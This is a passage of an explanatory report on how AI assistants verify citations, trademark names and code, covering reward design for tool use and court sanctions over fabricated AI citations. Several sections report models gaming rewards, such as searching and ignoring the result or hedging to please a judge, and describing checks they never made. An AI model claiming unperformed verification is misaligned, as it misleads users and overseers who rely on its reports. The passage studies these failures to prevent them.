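An assistant can often check its output while revealing less. Badalova and Mayr note that HalluCiteChecker uses local copies of its databases, so it can match references without sending them anywhere. A developer could do the same with the public dataset of US trademarks, but local copies go out of date and cover less than the web. For an invention, the assistant could search for each part separately so that no single query describes the whole, though a company that receives all the queries could still connect them. If these measures aren't enough, the assistant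 should ask before sending the query, because the user may prefer an unchecked draft.

### The load on public records

Many of the most useful records come from free services with limited capacity. An assistant can send far more queries than a person would, and a popular one could send them on behalf of millions of people. If assistants produced ten million drafts a day and made five lookups for each, they would send about 580 requests per second.

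Some services have already restricted access. According to Kim and colleagues, Semantic Scholar has cut back its free service since 2024, and OpenAlex began requiring users to identify themselves with an access key in early 2026. Rate limits and blocked requests also kept two citation checkers from completing the HALLMARK test. AI traffic may have contributed to these restrictions, but it isn't clear how much.

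Restrictions can also cause false alarms if a checker treats a failed lookup as if it had found no record, so heavy use by some assistants could make checks less accurate for everyone else. Semantic Scholar rejected the researchers' access key throughout their evaluation, and their program silently switched to a slower public connection. Developers can reduce the load on these services by storing recent results, so that a thousand drafts citing the same paper need only one lookup, and by downloading whole datasets where the owner offers them.

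### Warnings that users stop reading

If nine warnings in ten are false, users will probably start ignoring them. Similarly, doctors dismiss a large share of the drug interaction alerts they get from hospital software, often with good reason, because many of the alerts don't matter for the patient in question. It is a plausible guess that people treat warnings about citations or names the same way.

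If users ignore more warnings when many are false, a more sensitive check could lead to fewer corrections. Suppose users act on 30% of warnings from a checker with Sonnet's error rates, but 70% from one with Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Sonnet's checker catches 92% of faults, so users would correct about 27% of all faults. Gemini's catches only 48%, but users would correct 33%. The 30% and 70% are invented, and the result would reverse if users acted on more than about 36% of Sonnet's warnings.

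A warning can also be correct but trivial. When Kim and colleagues ran bibtex-updater on the ChatGPT citations, it wrongly flagged 13 of the 172 sound ones, mainly because of subtitles, punctuation, or a difference between the online and print years. Few users would want to stop work for any of these. An assistant can correct a punctuation mark without comment and save its warnings for problems that might change what the user does, such as a helmet called Nightwren or a paper that no database lists. But if a draft has no warnings, the user may trust it too much.

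## How the habit of checking can be trained

Developers can change how often a model checks its work by training it, or by steering it from outside while it runs. In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a task, a program gives each attempt a score called a reward, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the other. An attempt or response can include tool calls as well as text, so both methods also change how the model uses tools, sometimes in ways the developer didn't intend.

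### What a reward for correct answers leads to

Suppose an attempt gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Let *a* be the chance of a correct answer without a lookup and *b* the chance with one. These are also the average rewards, so a model that maximises its reward will make the lookup whenever *b* is greater than *a*. The reward doesn't penalise lookups, so the model will make one even if it only raises the chance of a correct answer from 99.00% to 99.01%.

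If each lookup costs *k*, the average reward with a lookup is *b* − *k*, and the lookup pays only when

*b* − *a* > *k*.

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) derive the same rule in a more general form. They point out that as the penalty for calling a tool falls to zero, any gain justifies a call.

A fixed penalty for each lookup still doesn't account for the stakes. Suppose that a citation has a 5% chance of being wrong, whether it is in a court brief or a reading list, and that a lookup catches 90% of errors. If the assistant fixes every error it finds, checking raises the chance that the citation is correct by 4.5 percentage points in both cases. The assistant therefore learns to check both citations if the penalty is below 0.045 and neither if it is higher.

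To fix this, the developer can subtract *w* for each error that reaches the user, where *w* is the loss the error would cause, adjusted for the chance that someone catches it later. A lookup is then worth making when *pdw* > *k*, where *p* is the chance of error, *d* is the detection rate, and *k* is the cost of the lookup. If *w* is $4,000 for the brief and 80 cents for the reading list, a lookup saves an average of $180 on the brief and less than four cents on the reading list. At five cents per lookup, only the brief is worth checking. Subtracting a penalty for false alarms as well gives the full decision rule.

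The training algorithm can undo this weighting. A common one, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same request, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. If all eight attempts at a brief have a correct citation, their rewards differ only in the penalty for lookups, and the division turns that small difference into a full-sized update against checking. With a 5% error rate, at least two groups in three would contain no error. A variant called Dr. GRPO avoids this problem by leaving out the division, but it lets a few errors with very large penalties dominate the training.

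None of the reward designs described below weights errors by the harm they would do.

### Tool use on easy problems

Zeng and colleagues measured how much 16 models overuse a tool that runs Python code. Each model answered 1,319 grade-school maths problems eight times without the tool. A problem counted as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly at least four times. The model then answered again, with the option of using the tool.

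| Models | Easy problems, no tool | Easy problems, tool available | Calls per easy problem | Calls per hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six frontier models | 93.2% | 86.4% | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| Four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools | 93.2% | 89.9% | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| Six general open models | 95.8% | 81.3% | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The models used the tool almost as often on easy problems as on hard ones, and all three groups did worse on easy problems when they had it. The loss was 4 points for GPT-5.2, 11 for Gemini 3 and 49 for Llama-3.2-3B, although two of the 16 models improved. In another test, where none of the tools was relevant to the question, the leading models correctly avoided using them 80% of the time and open models 63%.

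The accuracy losses are less certain than the call counts. Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty using the same no-tool answers whose scores they report, so some problems counted as easy by luck and would have scored lower on a second try even without a tool. Some of the changes also can't be due to the tool. GLM-4.6 made only 0.10 calls per hard problem, but its score on hard problems rose by 28 points when the tool was available. Even if every call had corrected a wrong answer, the calls could explain only 10 points of that rise.

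A reward for correct answers can explain why models make tool calls that achieve nothing, but not why they make calls that lower accuracy, since those lower the reward too. Zeng and colleagues attribute the harmful calls to models misjudging what they know. They had several models answer each problem 1,024 times without tools to estimate precisely how reliable each model was alone. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 calls on problems it got right more than 90% of the time unaided, yet often made none on problems it got right less than 20% of the time. The tool helped it most on problems it got right 20% to 40% of the time unaided, and began to lower its accuracy at about 80%.

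Zeng and colleagues also counted calls during training that rewarded only correct answers. On competition problems, the average for a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 2.2 to 6.8 calls. Some of that increase was probably useful, because the trained model also solved many more of these problems. To estimate how many calls were reasonable, the researchers took the largest number the model had needed for any correct answer before this training. All the models they trained exceeded that number.

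### Two ways to reduce needless calls

Zeng and colleagues first tried to reduce needless tool calls through preference training. They took many attempts at the same grade-school problem, paired one that succeeded with zero or one call with one that made far more, and trained the model to prefer the one with fewer calls. Calls fell by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, a model already trained to use tools heavily, and its accuracy rose by about 3 points. For Qwen3-8B, calls fell by only 22.7%. Most of the test problems were at grade-school level, where there were many needless calls to remove.

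They also tried penalizing calls. A wrong answer earned −1 and a correct one earned 1, minus 0.05 for each call. Since the gap between right and wrong is 2, a call raises the expected reward if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than about 2.5 percentage points. Calls fell by 66.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem, and by 60.7% for a 32-billion-parameter one, from 2.8 to 1.1. Average accuracy changed by about a point for each model.

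The figure for the smaller model should be read with some caution. An appendix table on the same reward, with different training settings, lists between 4.7 and 5.1 calls per problem, hardly fewer than before, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. All the experiments used maths problems and a code interpreter, and Zeng and colleagues say the findings may not carry over to search engines.

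### Charging only for calls the model didn't need

A fixed penalty for each call discourages useful calls as well as useless ones. Two later projects instead made the reward depend on whether the model could do the task without help, so whether a call counts as necessary varies by model.

Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LocalAgent*, trained a small model to judge whether photographs show the same physical object. The model can send a suspicious region, such as a logo, to image-matching tools that return similarity scores. Before training, the researchers ran the model on each example with and without those scores. They labelled an example "no tool" if the model was right unaided and "use tool" if it was right only with the scores, then changed some labels of both kinds to "uncertain" so that the model wouldn't learn the boundary too rigidly. The reward for a correct answer is

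*r* = *αR*(accuracy) + *βR*(tool) + *γR*(format),

where the tool term is higher when the model follows the label. For a wrong answer, the tool and format terms together can add or subtract only a small amount. Without that limit, a model could earn a good reward by using its tools as instructed and still answering wrongly.

The trained model was right 80.7% of the time and used the tools on 12% of examples. The same model trained without tools was right 75.8% of the time. Training with the tools but without the labels gave 79.4% accuracy and tool use on 31% of examples, so the labels removed more than half of the calls without reducing accuracy. But the model may now use the tools too rarely. Among the examples that a baseline model got wrong, it called the tools on only 11% of the image pairs and 23% of the multiple-choice questions. The tools couldn't have fixed all of those errors, but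 a trademark search that ran on only a quarter of the risky names would be of little use.

In *Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used a similar label for an agent that answers questions about pictures with the help of web search. The model first answered each of 5,000 training questions once without searching. If that answer was right, the model later received only a tenth of the usual reward for correctness when it searched on the same question.

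Using a single answer to label whether a question needs a search is risky. Suppose the model gets a question right 60% of the time alone and 95% of the time with a search. If its one unaided answer is right, the average reward from then on is 0.095 for searching and 0.6 for not searching. The training then discourages a search that would cut the error rate from 40% to 5%. Developers could reduce this problem by running each question several times without search and penalizing searches only if the model answers correctly every time.

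### Paying extra for searches

Some developers might try to encourage checking by adding a bonus *s* for each lookup. The model then earns the most reward by searching whenever *b* + *s* > *a*, even if the search lowers the chance of a correct answer by almost *s*.

In one version of their training, Sathish and colleagues added a reward for search queries that a stronger model rated useful, but did not penalize needless searches. The agent searched on about 98% of questions in both main tests, compared with 80% and 60% for the baseline, even though the extra reward applied only to correct answers. Its accuracy rose by 1 to 3 points. When the researchers added the penalty and also trained the agent to mark which search results were useful, it searched on about 60% of questions and its accuracy was 8 to 9 points above the baseline.

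### Rewards that discourage guessing

Rewarding only correct answers can also lead to too few lookups. In *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), agents answered questions that combine many clues. Any attempt that ran past a length limit earned nothing, so a long search risked losing the reward. Agents rewarded only for correct answers made fewer tool calls as training went on, and tended to guess from a few of the clues without checking the rest.

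The alternative that Zhang and colleagues propose, CaRR, rewards claims that the cited pages support. Before training, a model splits each question into single statements. A statement counts only if the agent's answer names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and a chain of other supported statements connects it to the final answer. With *C* equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

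*R* = (1 − *α*)*C* + *αCS*,

where *S* is the share of statements that count, relative to the best attempt in the group, and *α* is 0.3. A correct answer with no support earns 0.7, a correct answer with the best support earns 1, and a wrong answer earns nothing.

Across four tests, this raised average accuracy by 5.1 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 2.6 points for a 30-billion-parameter one, compared with rewarding correct answers alone. When the agents could read and write twice as much text, the gains were 8.0 and 6.0 points. The larger agent also cited 4.3 pages per answer instead of 3.5. When Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement for a connecting chain, agents collected supported facts unrelated to the answer. When they rewarded support in wrong answers too, the smaller model did worse on all four tests. They also counted at most 20 cited pages, so that agents couldn't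 gain by citing everything.

Of the group, this design is probably the best for citations, because it rewards a lookup only if the lookup leads to a supported claim. Its weakness is that a language model decides what counts as support, and in the studies of citation support, such judges accepted some claims that experts rejected.

*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses agents that answer while they still have doubts. In one puzzle, an object is under one of four cups, and the agent can lift cups before it answers. Before each action, the agent writes down which answers it still considers possible. The untrained models often listed several cups and then guessed anyway, which resembles the gap Cheng and colleagues found between recognising a need and acting on it.

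A simulator knows the rules of each puzzle, so it can calculate the exact probability of every answer given what the agent has seen. The reward for an action is

*R* = log *π*\*(action | evidence),

where *π*\* is the probability that an ideal player with the same evidence would choose that action. If two cups remain, lifting one of them earns about 0 and naming one earns −7.42, even if the guess happens to be right. A reward for correct answers would treat that lucky guess as a full success.

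Sin and colleagues trained three models and tested each on three sets of tasks. Their training raised accuracy by an average of 17.1 points, while training with GRPO on correct answers alone lowered it by 1 point. When the evidence was insufficient and the model's own note listed several possible answers, the untrained models still answered 3% to 68% of the time, depending on the model and test, and the trained models 0.1% to 2.2% of the time. The improvement came mostly from acting on the notes, since training didn't make them consistently more accurate. In a separate run, rewarding accurate notes without rewarding the action brought no gain.

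The method needs a simulator built on the probability of each observation, and nobody knows those probabilities for a live trademark register. A developer could build such a simulator for citations, though, by taking a large bibliography and hiding a known share of it. The simulator could then calculate how likely a citation is to be fictitious after each empty search, and the reward could favour searching again after the first empty result and flagging the citation after the second.

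### Steering a model without retraining it

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) left the models unchanged in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*. They built When2Tool, a set of tasks in 18 simulated settings, with 2,700 tasks for testing. The tasks range from easy ones, such as naming the capital of France, to ones that are almost impossible without a tool, such as looking up an invented person.

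Instructions gave poor control over when models used tools. Telling six models to use tools "only if necessary" hardly changed their behaviour. Telling them that tools were expensive cut calls by 0.46 per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, because the models also skipped calls they needed. For each call saved, accuracy fell nearly three times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones.

The method that Sun and colleagues propose works in three steps:

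1. A linear probe reads the model's hidden states after it has processed the request and estimates the chance that it needs a tool.
2. A program compares the estimate with a threshold.
3. The program starts the model's reply with a short sentence, saying either that it can solve the task directly or that it needs a tool, and the model continues from there.

The probe trains in seconds on 900 examples. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96, higher than confidence scores typically reach on realistic factual questions. The method cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. On hard tasks, where skipped calls do the most damage, accuracy fell by only 0.8 points. The two Llama models did not fully follow the opening sentence, so the program had to force the format of their replies.

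These tasks probably make the need to check easier to recognise than in ordinary work, where a citation to an invented paper looks like a citation to a real one. The probe also reads the request before the model has written anything. For a pre-delivery check, it would have to read the hidden states at each citation or package name in the draft, which Sun and colleagues didn't test.

The developer can change the probe's threshold at any time without retraining the model, and can set it lower for a court brief than for a reading list. But the threshold for the court citation in the earlier example was an error chance of about 1 in 12,000, and a probe trained on 900 examples can't measure risks that small.

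### How training can go wrong

A model rewarded for the act of checking could search for a paper's title, ignore the result and still get the reward. Using another model to judge the final text has similar problems. When Sathish and colleagues tried this, their agent began to write longer answers that hedged or gave several possibilities, and the judge sometimes scored these well. A safer approach is to plant known faults in drafts, reward the model for correcting them, and penalise it for changing anything that was correct.

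A model may also make a useful lookup and then not use the result. Sathish and colleagues analysed an earlier search agent and found that it still answered wrongly in over 28% of the cases where it had sent a suitable query and retrieved relevant evidence. GPT-5 nano likewise repeatedly used links that its checker had flagged. Rewards for correct answers penalise this, but they don't identify which step failed. Training the agent to mark useful results seems to have helped, since it raised accuracy by 4 to 7 points over the version that only penalised needless searches.

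Some models describe a check without making it. When Sun and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to reason about whether it needed a tool before acting, it often wrote that it would call one but never issued a valid call. Its accuracy fell from 83% to 48%. The model was failing to follow a format, but a badly designed reward could train a model to do the same thing deliberately. If the judge sees only the final text, it may reward the sentence "I have verified all the references" as much as actual verification. The training program should therefore use the log of tool calls to confirm that a check was made.

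Labels and thresholds become outdated as a model improves. Guo and colleagues, like Sathish and colleagues, decided which examples needed a tool by testing the model before training. A later version will correctly answer some questions the earlier one couldn't, and its mix of errors may change, as the mix of citation errors did between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each new model also needs a retrained probe because its hidden states differ. Sin and colleagues partly deal with this by including the agent's measured accuracy in their reward, so an agent that is often wrong gains less by answering early.

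A developer can watch for outdated thresholds for checking by reviewing a random sample of the items the model skipped. This works well for common errors but poorly for rare ones. If 100 skipped citations are all correct, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%.

### Learned judgement or a fixed rule

The alternative to this training is a rule that certain outputs are always checked. Ordinary software can extract every reference from a court brief, or every package name from an install command, and look each one up regardless of the model's confidence. Such a rule is easy to test and keeps working when the developer replaces the model.

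The fixed rule is also very hard to beat with learned judgement when errors are expensive. Suppose a model checks the half of the citations in court briefs that it doubts and skips the rest, and its judgement is so good that the checked half contains 99% of the errors. If 5% of all citations are wrong, one in 1,000 of the skipped citations is still wrong. With the invented figures used earlier, checking a skipped citation prevents an average loss of $3.60, about 12 times the 30 cents or so that the check costs, so the fixed rule is still better.

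For short functions the result is the opposite, and a rule that covered all code would mostly raise false alarms. A developer could narrow the rule to long passages, but simple rules can't easily distinguish one of fifty rough ideas for a name from the name the owner will print on boxes, because that requires interpreting the conversation. A model can do this, but it also has to notice claims with no fixed format, such as a sentence calling a bicycle light the first of its kind.

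A rule has to trigger the lookup directly, not just tell the model to think again. Sin and colleagues tried a program that rejected each agent's first answer and asked the agent to check whether it had enough evidence. This raised the untrained models' accuracy by 6 to 11 points on simulated household tasks, but changed it by less than 2 points on the other two sets of tasks. In the cups puzzle and two similar ones, the models gathered more evidence in only 2% to 17% of cases and repeated their answer in the rest.

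Fixed rules seem most sensible for references in formal documents and for package names, where lookups take little effort and software can recognise what to check. The assistant can use learned judgement to decide whether to check names, ideas and ordinary code, and what to do when a lookup returns a partial match.

### Training data for citations, names and code

None of the experiments above trained a model to check its own drafts against registers and databases. A developer who wanted to do this would need drafts with reliable labels, preferably written by the model itself so that they contain its own kinds of errors. The same item should also appear in requests with different stakes, because otherwise the model may learn to treat all citations the same way. For preference training, one pair could favour looking up a citation for a court brief, and another could favour leaving the same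 citation unchecked in a quick reading list.

| What the label says | Where it can come from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The cited paper exists | Several bibliographic databases | A paper that none of them lists may still be real |
| The paper supports the sentence | A specialist who reads it | Specialists can disagree |
| The package exists | A dated copy of the registry | Whether it is safe to install |
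| The code matches a public project | An index of public code | Whether the model copied it or wrote it independently |
| The licence allows this use | The project's licence file, if it is accurate | Conflicting licences, and whether a short match matters legally |
| The exact name is registered | A dated copy of the trademark register | Unregistered names |
| The name is too close to another | Trademark office refusals, or a lawyer's opinion | How a court would decide |

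Package names are the easiest to label, since a dated copy of the registry shows whether each one existed on that day. Citations are nearly as easy if the developer uses the simulated bibliography described above, because it records which entries are real even when the simulated search can't find them. Labeling whether a source supports a claim takes much more work. A developer might pay specialists to label a few thousand examples and use them to test a cheaper judge model.

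For code, the developer can have the model complete the openings of well-known functions, as Xu and colleagues did, and look for close matches to the originals. Software can compare the texts and read the stated licences. But if two copies carry different licences, or the match is only eight lines in a product with thousands of lines, only a lawyer can say whether the firm has a problem. In those cases, it is safest to teach the model to rewrite the passage.

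Names are the hardest outputs to train a model to check. Trademark refusals, like the 115 that Katyal and Kesari collected, are useful because each one cites the earlier trademarks that caused it. Training could reward the model for the share of those trademarks that its searches find, which needs no legal opinion. There are no equally good examples of free names, because a name that nobody has challenged may still conflict with another. Lawyers would have to grade borderline pairs, such as Nitewren and Dusk Wren, and would sometimes disagree. When they do, training should reward the model for finding the earlier name and describing the similarity accurately, rather than for predicting who would win in court.

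## Who is responsible for checking, and what the user should be told

If the bicycle-light firm prints a false claim on its box, the firm will be held responsible, although the assistant that drafted the claim could have looked up the cited paper in seconds. It isn't obvious which of them should have checked. The best evidence comes from the courts, which since 2023 have repeatedly decided who was at fault when a brief cited invented cases.

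### The argument that whoever signs should check

1. People rely on a document because someone has put their name to it.
2. That person knows what the document is for, and may hold records that the assistant can't reach.
3. Someone has to answer for errors, and a court can't fine or disbar software.
4. So the person who signs or publishes has the duty to verify, and the assistant need only be candid about what it did and didn't check.

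A murder appeal in New Mexico supports step 2. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that the defence lawyer's brief contained police testimony and witnesses that ChatGPT had made up. The trial record was the obvious place to check them. The lawyer needed it for the appeal anyway, and a general-purpose assistant probably couldn't search it. The state's Supreme Court fined him $5,000, according to Law360's *New Mexico Atty Hit With $5K Fine For Bot-Tainted Brief*.

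Rule 11 of the federal court rules treats a lawyer's signature as a promise that a filing has a proper basis in fact and law. A lawyer who signs a junior colleague's draft is responsible for it, and Law Week Colorado's *Rule 11 Is enough* argues that the same is true of a draft written by an AI.

One objection is that many people who sign documents lack the means or skill to verify them. The Tenth Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Denver, ruled against a man without a lawyer and added that it would also have dismissed his appeal for misusing AI. Someone in that position may have no legal database and little practice in reading judgments. Defenders can reply that the assistant solves this by saying plainly that it checked nothing, which tells even a novice what to do next. But people tend to stop reading warnings that come with every answer.

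The duty also hasn't been enough on its own. Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, said that lawyers already had to check their filings but the court kept seeing AI-assisted ones they hadn't checked, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). Step 4 also doesn't follow from step 3, because the fact that someone must answer for an error doesn't mean that nobody else should try to prevent it.

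### The argument that whoever can check most cheaply should

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called the party who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost the "cheapest cost avoider". Applied to AI assistants, the argument runs:

1. An error is worth preventing if prevention costs less than the expected loss.
2. If two parties could prevent the same error equally well, the one who can do so for less should do it.
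3. An assistant with database access can confirm that a source exists for a few cents, while a person needs several minutes.
4. So the assistant should make that check, whoever signs.

Checking the 40 citations in a brief would cost $600 if a lawyer who charges $300 an hour spent three minutes on each, and $2 if the assistant did it at five cents per lookup.

The condition in step 2 is the weak point, because the two parties usually can't prevent the same errors equally well. The law firm Steptoe notes that a link to a real case doesn't show that the case supports the sentence, is still good law or fits the facts. A lawyer who knows the dispute can judge those things better than most assistants can. The conclusion therefore holds for checking that a cited source exists, but for little else.

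A developer that pays for the lookups but doesn't bear the losses from errors could save money by skipping checks that are worth making. Competition may partly correct this. Steptoe describes a rebuilt version of CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters' legal assistant, whose main selling point is verification. But CoCounsel is for lawyers, and people using a free chatbot to fight an eviction may not get the same protection.

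### What courts have decided

Courts have put the duty on the lawyer, including lawyers who had asked someone else to check. Steptoe, Colorado Politics (2026), Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) and Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describe these four cases:

| Case | Who checked the AI's citations before filing | Sanction |
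|---|---|---|
| *Noland v. Land of the Free*, California | Three other chatbots | $10,000 |
| *Amarsingh v. Frontier Airlines*, Tenth Circuit | Nobody | $1,000, and a referral to Maryland's attorney regulators |
| *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, California | Nobody, because the paralegal thought the lawyer had | $1,500 |
| *Leiske v. Kidd*, Delaware | A junior lawyer and a paralegal | $2,500 |

In *Noland*, the lawyer used ChatGPT to improve his brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok to look for errors, but 21 of its 23 case quotations were fabricated. According to Steptoe, models check citations well when they have the source text and instructions to compare against it, and can fail badly when they don't.

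The lawyer in *Del Biaggio* had added quotations during breaks in another trial and asked his paralegal to verify them. The court held that the plan would have been wrong even if it had worked, because a lawyer must personally read the cases an argument depends on. It also thought he should have been suspicious of quotations that made his exact point, since he hadn't found them when he researched the same issue earlier.

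The $5,000 loss assumed earlier for a false citation in a brief is within the range of these fines, but a fine may be the smallest part of the loss. The State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026) describes a criminal appeal in which the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, removed the defendant's appointed lawyer and refused to pay the lawyer for his work.

Several people can be at fault for the same citation. In a patent case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) found that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated authorities had broken Rule 11. It released one and sanctioned the other four in proportion to their roles.

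### The Tenth Circuit's rule

On 20 November 2026, the Tenth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to adopt a rule on AI-assisted filings. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Tenth Circuit's *FRAP and Local Rules*. РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), an account based on court documents and Reuters, gives its main requirements. Lawyers and people representing themselves may use AI, but they must certify that a human has confirmed that:

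- every cited authority exists
- the quotations and citations are accurate
- the cited decisions support the arguments

The court can disregard an argument, strike out the document, dismiss the appeal, impose a fine, make the filer pay the other side's costs or start disciplinary proceedings.

Under this rule, an assistant's check can't replace the lawyer's. Other courts have used similar wording. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires verification "by a person responsible for the document".

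The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, considered a similar rule but dropped it in 2024 after lawyers objected. Most of the reported objections were that existing rules were enough, but one lawyer, Gary Sasso, thought the proposal too weak. In an emailed comment that Courthouse News (2024) published, he complained that a lawyer could have ChatGPT write a brief and then have a first-year associate confirm only that the cases existed and that the brief reported them accurately. The Tenth Circuit's rule may be open to a related criticism. The checks it lists cover the cases a brief cites, but a brief also implies that no binding decision goes the other way, and someone could check every citation without searching for such a decision.

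Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks court cases involving invented citations, says their number has fallen worldwide this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). His explanation gives some support to each of the two positions. But his count includes only errors that someone noticed, and the Fifth Circuit has observed that the errors are now often false quotations or statements attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise.

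### A correction that kept the error

*Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026) shows how such an error can survive a correction. On 27 January 2026, the defendants told Delaware's Court of Chancery that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented citations, quotations and legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI without verifying the citations and filed a corrected brief. It removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the inaccurate descriptions of the cases.

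For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf almost always have a financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real case about the use of company money for personal benefit, but it does not contain that idea.

A database lookup would have passed this citation both before and after the edit. Searching the judgment for the quoted words would have exposed the original version but not the corrected one, which no longer contained a quotation. The edit made the error harder for software to find. An assistant that finds a false quotation should go back to the source and rewrite the claim to fit it, or drop the claim.

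Judge Will held that the duty to make a reasonable inquiry is "nondelegable", so a lawyer can't meet it by relying on a paralegal, let alone an AI. Brinsa reports that the lawyer, who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, had to pay the $2,500 himself. The firm avoided a sanction because it had required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees.

### How both duties can apply

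The two arguments conflict only over whether the assistant's duty stops at candour. Will calls the duty nondelegable, which means that a lawyer who hands over the work is still responsible for it. That doesn't require the lawyer to do all the checking, so the assistant can check the document first, just as a junior lawyer can check a draft that a partner will sign.

The assistant can sensibly do the checks that need only a lookup, such as whether a case exists, whether its details are right and whether a quotation appears in it. The person who signs the document then reads the source and decides whether it supports the point. The assistant should take on more of the checking when the user is less able to do it, so it has more reason to check citations for someone without a lawyer than for a law firm with its own library.

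The assistant and the user would both do some of this work. That is probably worthwhile for a court citation, since the two checks will miss different errors and even a second lookup was worth the effort in the earlier example. For a throwaway reading list, neither may need to check.

Developers' published standards call for careful work as well as candour. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude lists, among the habits of a good professional, "Doing careful work even if no one will check it" and "Being honest about what you did and didn't do". OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, directs models to express uncertainty when it matters and ranks a confident wrong answer below both a hedged one and no answer. These general standards don't specify which outputs the assistant should look up.

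OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use make users responsible for checking output. In 2025, OpenAI's terms required users to evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, and Anthropic's consumer terms required them to confirm output independently before relying on it. Such terms can affect who bears a loss, but few people read them, so they are a poor way to tell a user that the assistant hasn't checked a particular citation.

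### Whether a check makes people less careful

The decision rule assumed that an assistant's check doesn't make later readers less careful, but experiments suggest that signs of checking affect trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues found in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. Trust fell among people who looked at the citations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with help from a model that was sometimes wrong. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while links to sources reduced reliance on wrong ones. Neither experiment tested a message saying that the assistant had checked its work, but together they suggest that readers benefit more from a source they can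 open than from a general assurance.

For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students, 35 of whom used language models. They describe a cycle in which a failure alerts users to a risk, and users respond with measures such as verifying output, then find reasons to accept the remaining risk until the next failure. If this is right, an assistant that removes the most visible errors may also remove the reminders that keep people checking, though interviews can't measure how large that effect is.

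A reader who is told that citations were checked may read them less carefully. How much harm this does depends on which errors the check covers. If invented sources are the only concern, a check that catches 90% of them helps even if the reader stops looking for them, as long as the reader would have caught fewer than 90%. But suppose that 1,000 citations include 10 invented sources and 150 real sources that don't support their claims, and that a careful reader would catch 8 of the first kind and 60 of the second. A check that caught every invented source would catch only two more errors than the reader would have. If the words "all citations verified" made the reader catch 57 unsupported claims instead of 60, the check would do more harm than good, assuming all the errors are equally serious.

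These figures are made up, but current assistants do seem to make unsupported claims far more often than they invent sources. The assistant should therefore say which question it checked and which it left to the reader.

### How to report a check

A useful report names the record checked and gives the query, the date, the result and anything important that the search didn't cover. Some courts already ask for parts of this. Shawnee County District Court's *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* directs filers to check AI-generated text against printed law reports, traditional legal databases or other reliable means. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes an order that required one litigant to name the AI tool, identify the pages it had produced and confirm that a human had reviewed them. Under either requirement, a reader still wouldn't learn what someone searched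 for, which matters most when a search finds nothing.

Here are some examples for the bicycle-light launch plan, with invented results:

| Item | Bad wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | "All references have been verified." | "Crossref lists Marsh and Okafor (2018) with this title, journal and author list (title search, 3 March). I could read only the abstract. It gives the doubled distance but not the test conditions, so read the full paper before printing the claim." |
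| Name | "Nitewren is available." | "I searched the US federal trademark register on 3 March for Nitewren, Nightwren and Knight Wren in classes 9, 11 and 12. Nightwren is registered for bicycle helmets, which could be a serious conflict. I didn't search state registers, unregistered names or other countries." |
| Code | "This code is original and safe to use." | "A search of public GitHub code on 3 March found no close match for the sign-up form. It didn't cover private projects or code hosted elsewhere. The email package is in the npm registry and its project page gives the same install name, but I didn't inspect its code." |

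The bad versions are short and sound helpful, but each is a stronger claim than a search could establish. The better versions also include what the owner should do or worry about next.

Ordinary software should fill in the record checked, the query used and the date from the log of tool calls, because models sometimes describe checks they never made. The model can then explain the result.

A report this long on every item in a draft would be tiresome to read. The assistant can start with problems that need a decision, summarize the routine results in one line, and keep the full log for anyone who wants it. For the reading list, "I haven't checked these references" is enough. The report should usually go in the message to the user rather than in the launch plan, which the owner might accidentally forward to a printer with the report still in it.

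### When the assistant cannot check, or the user says not to

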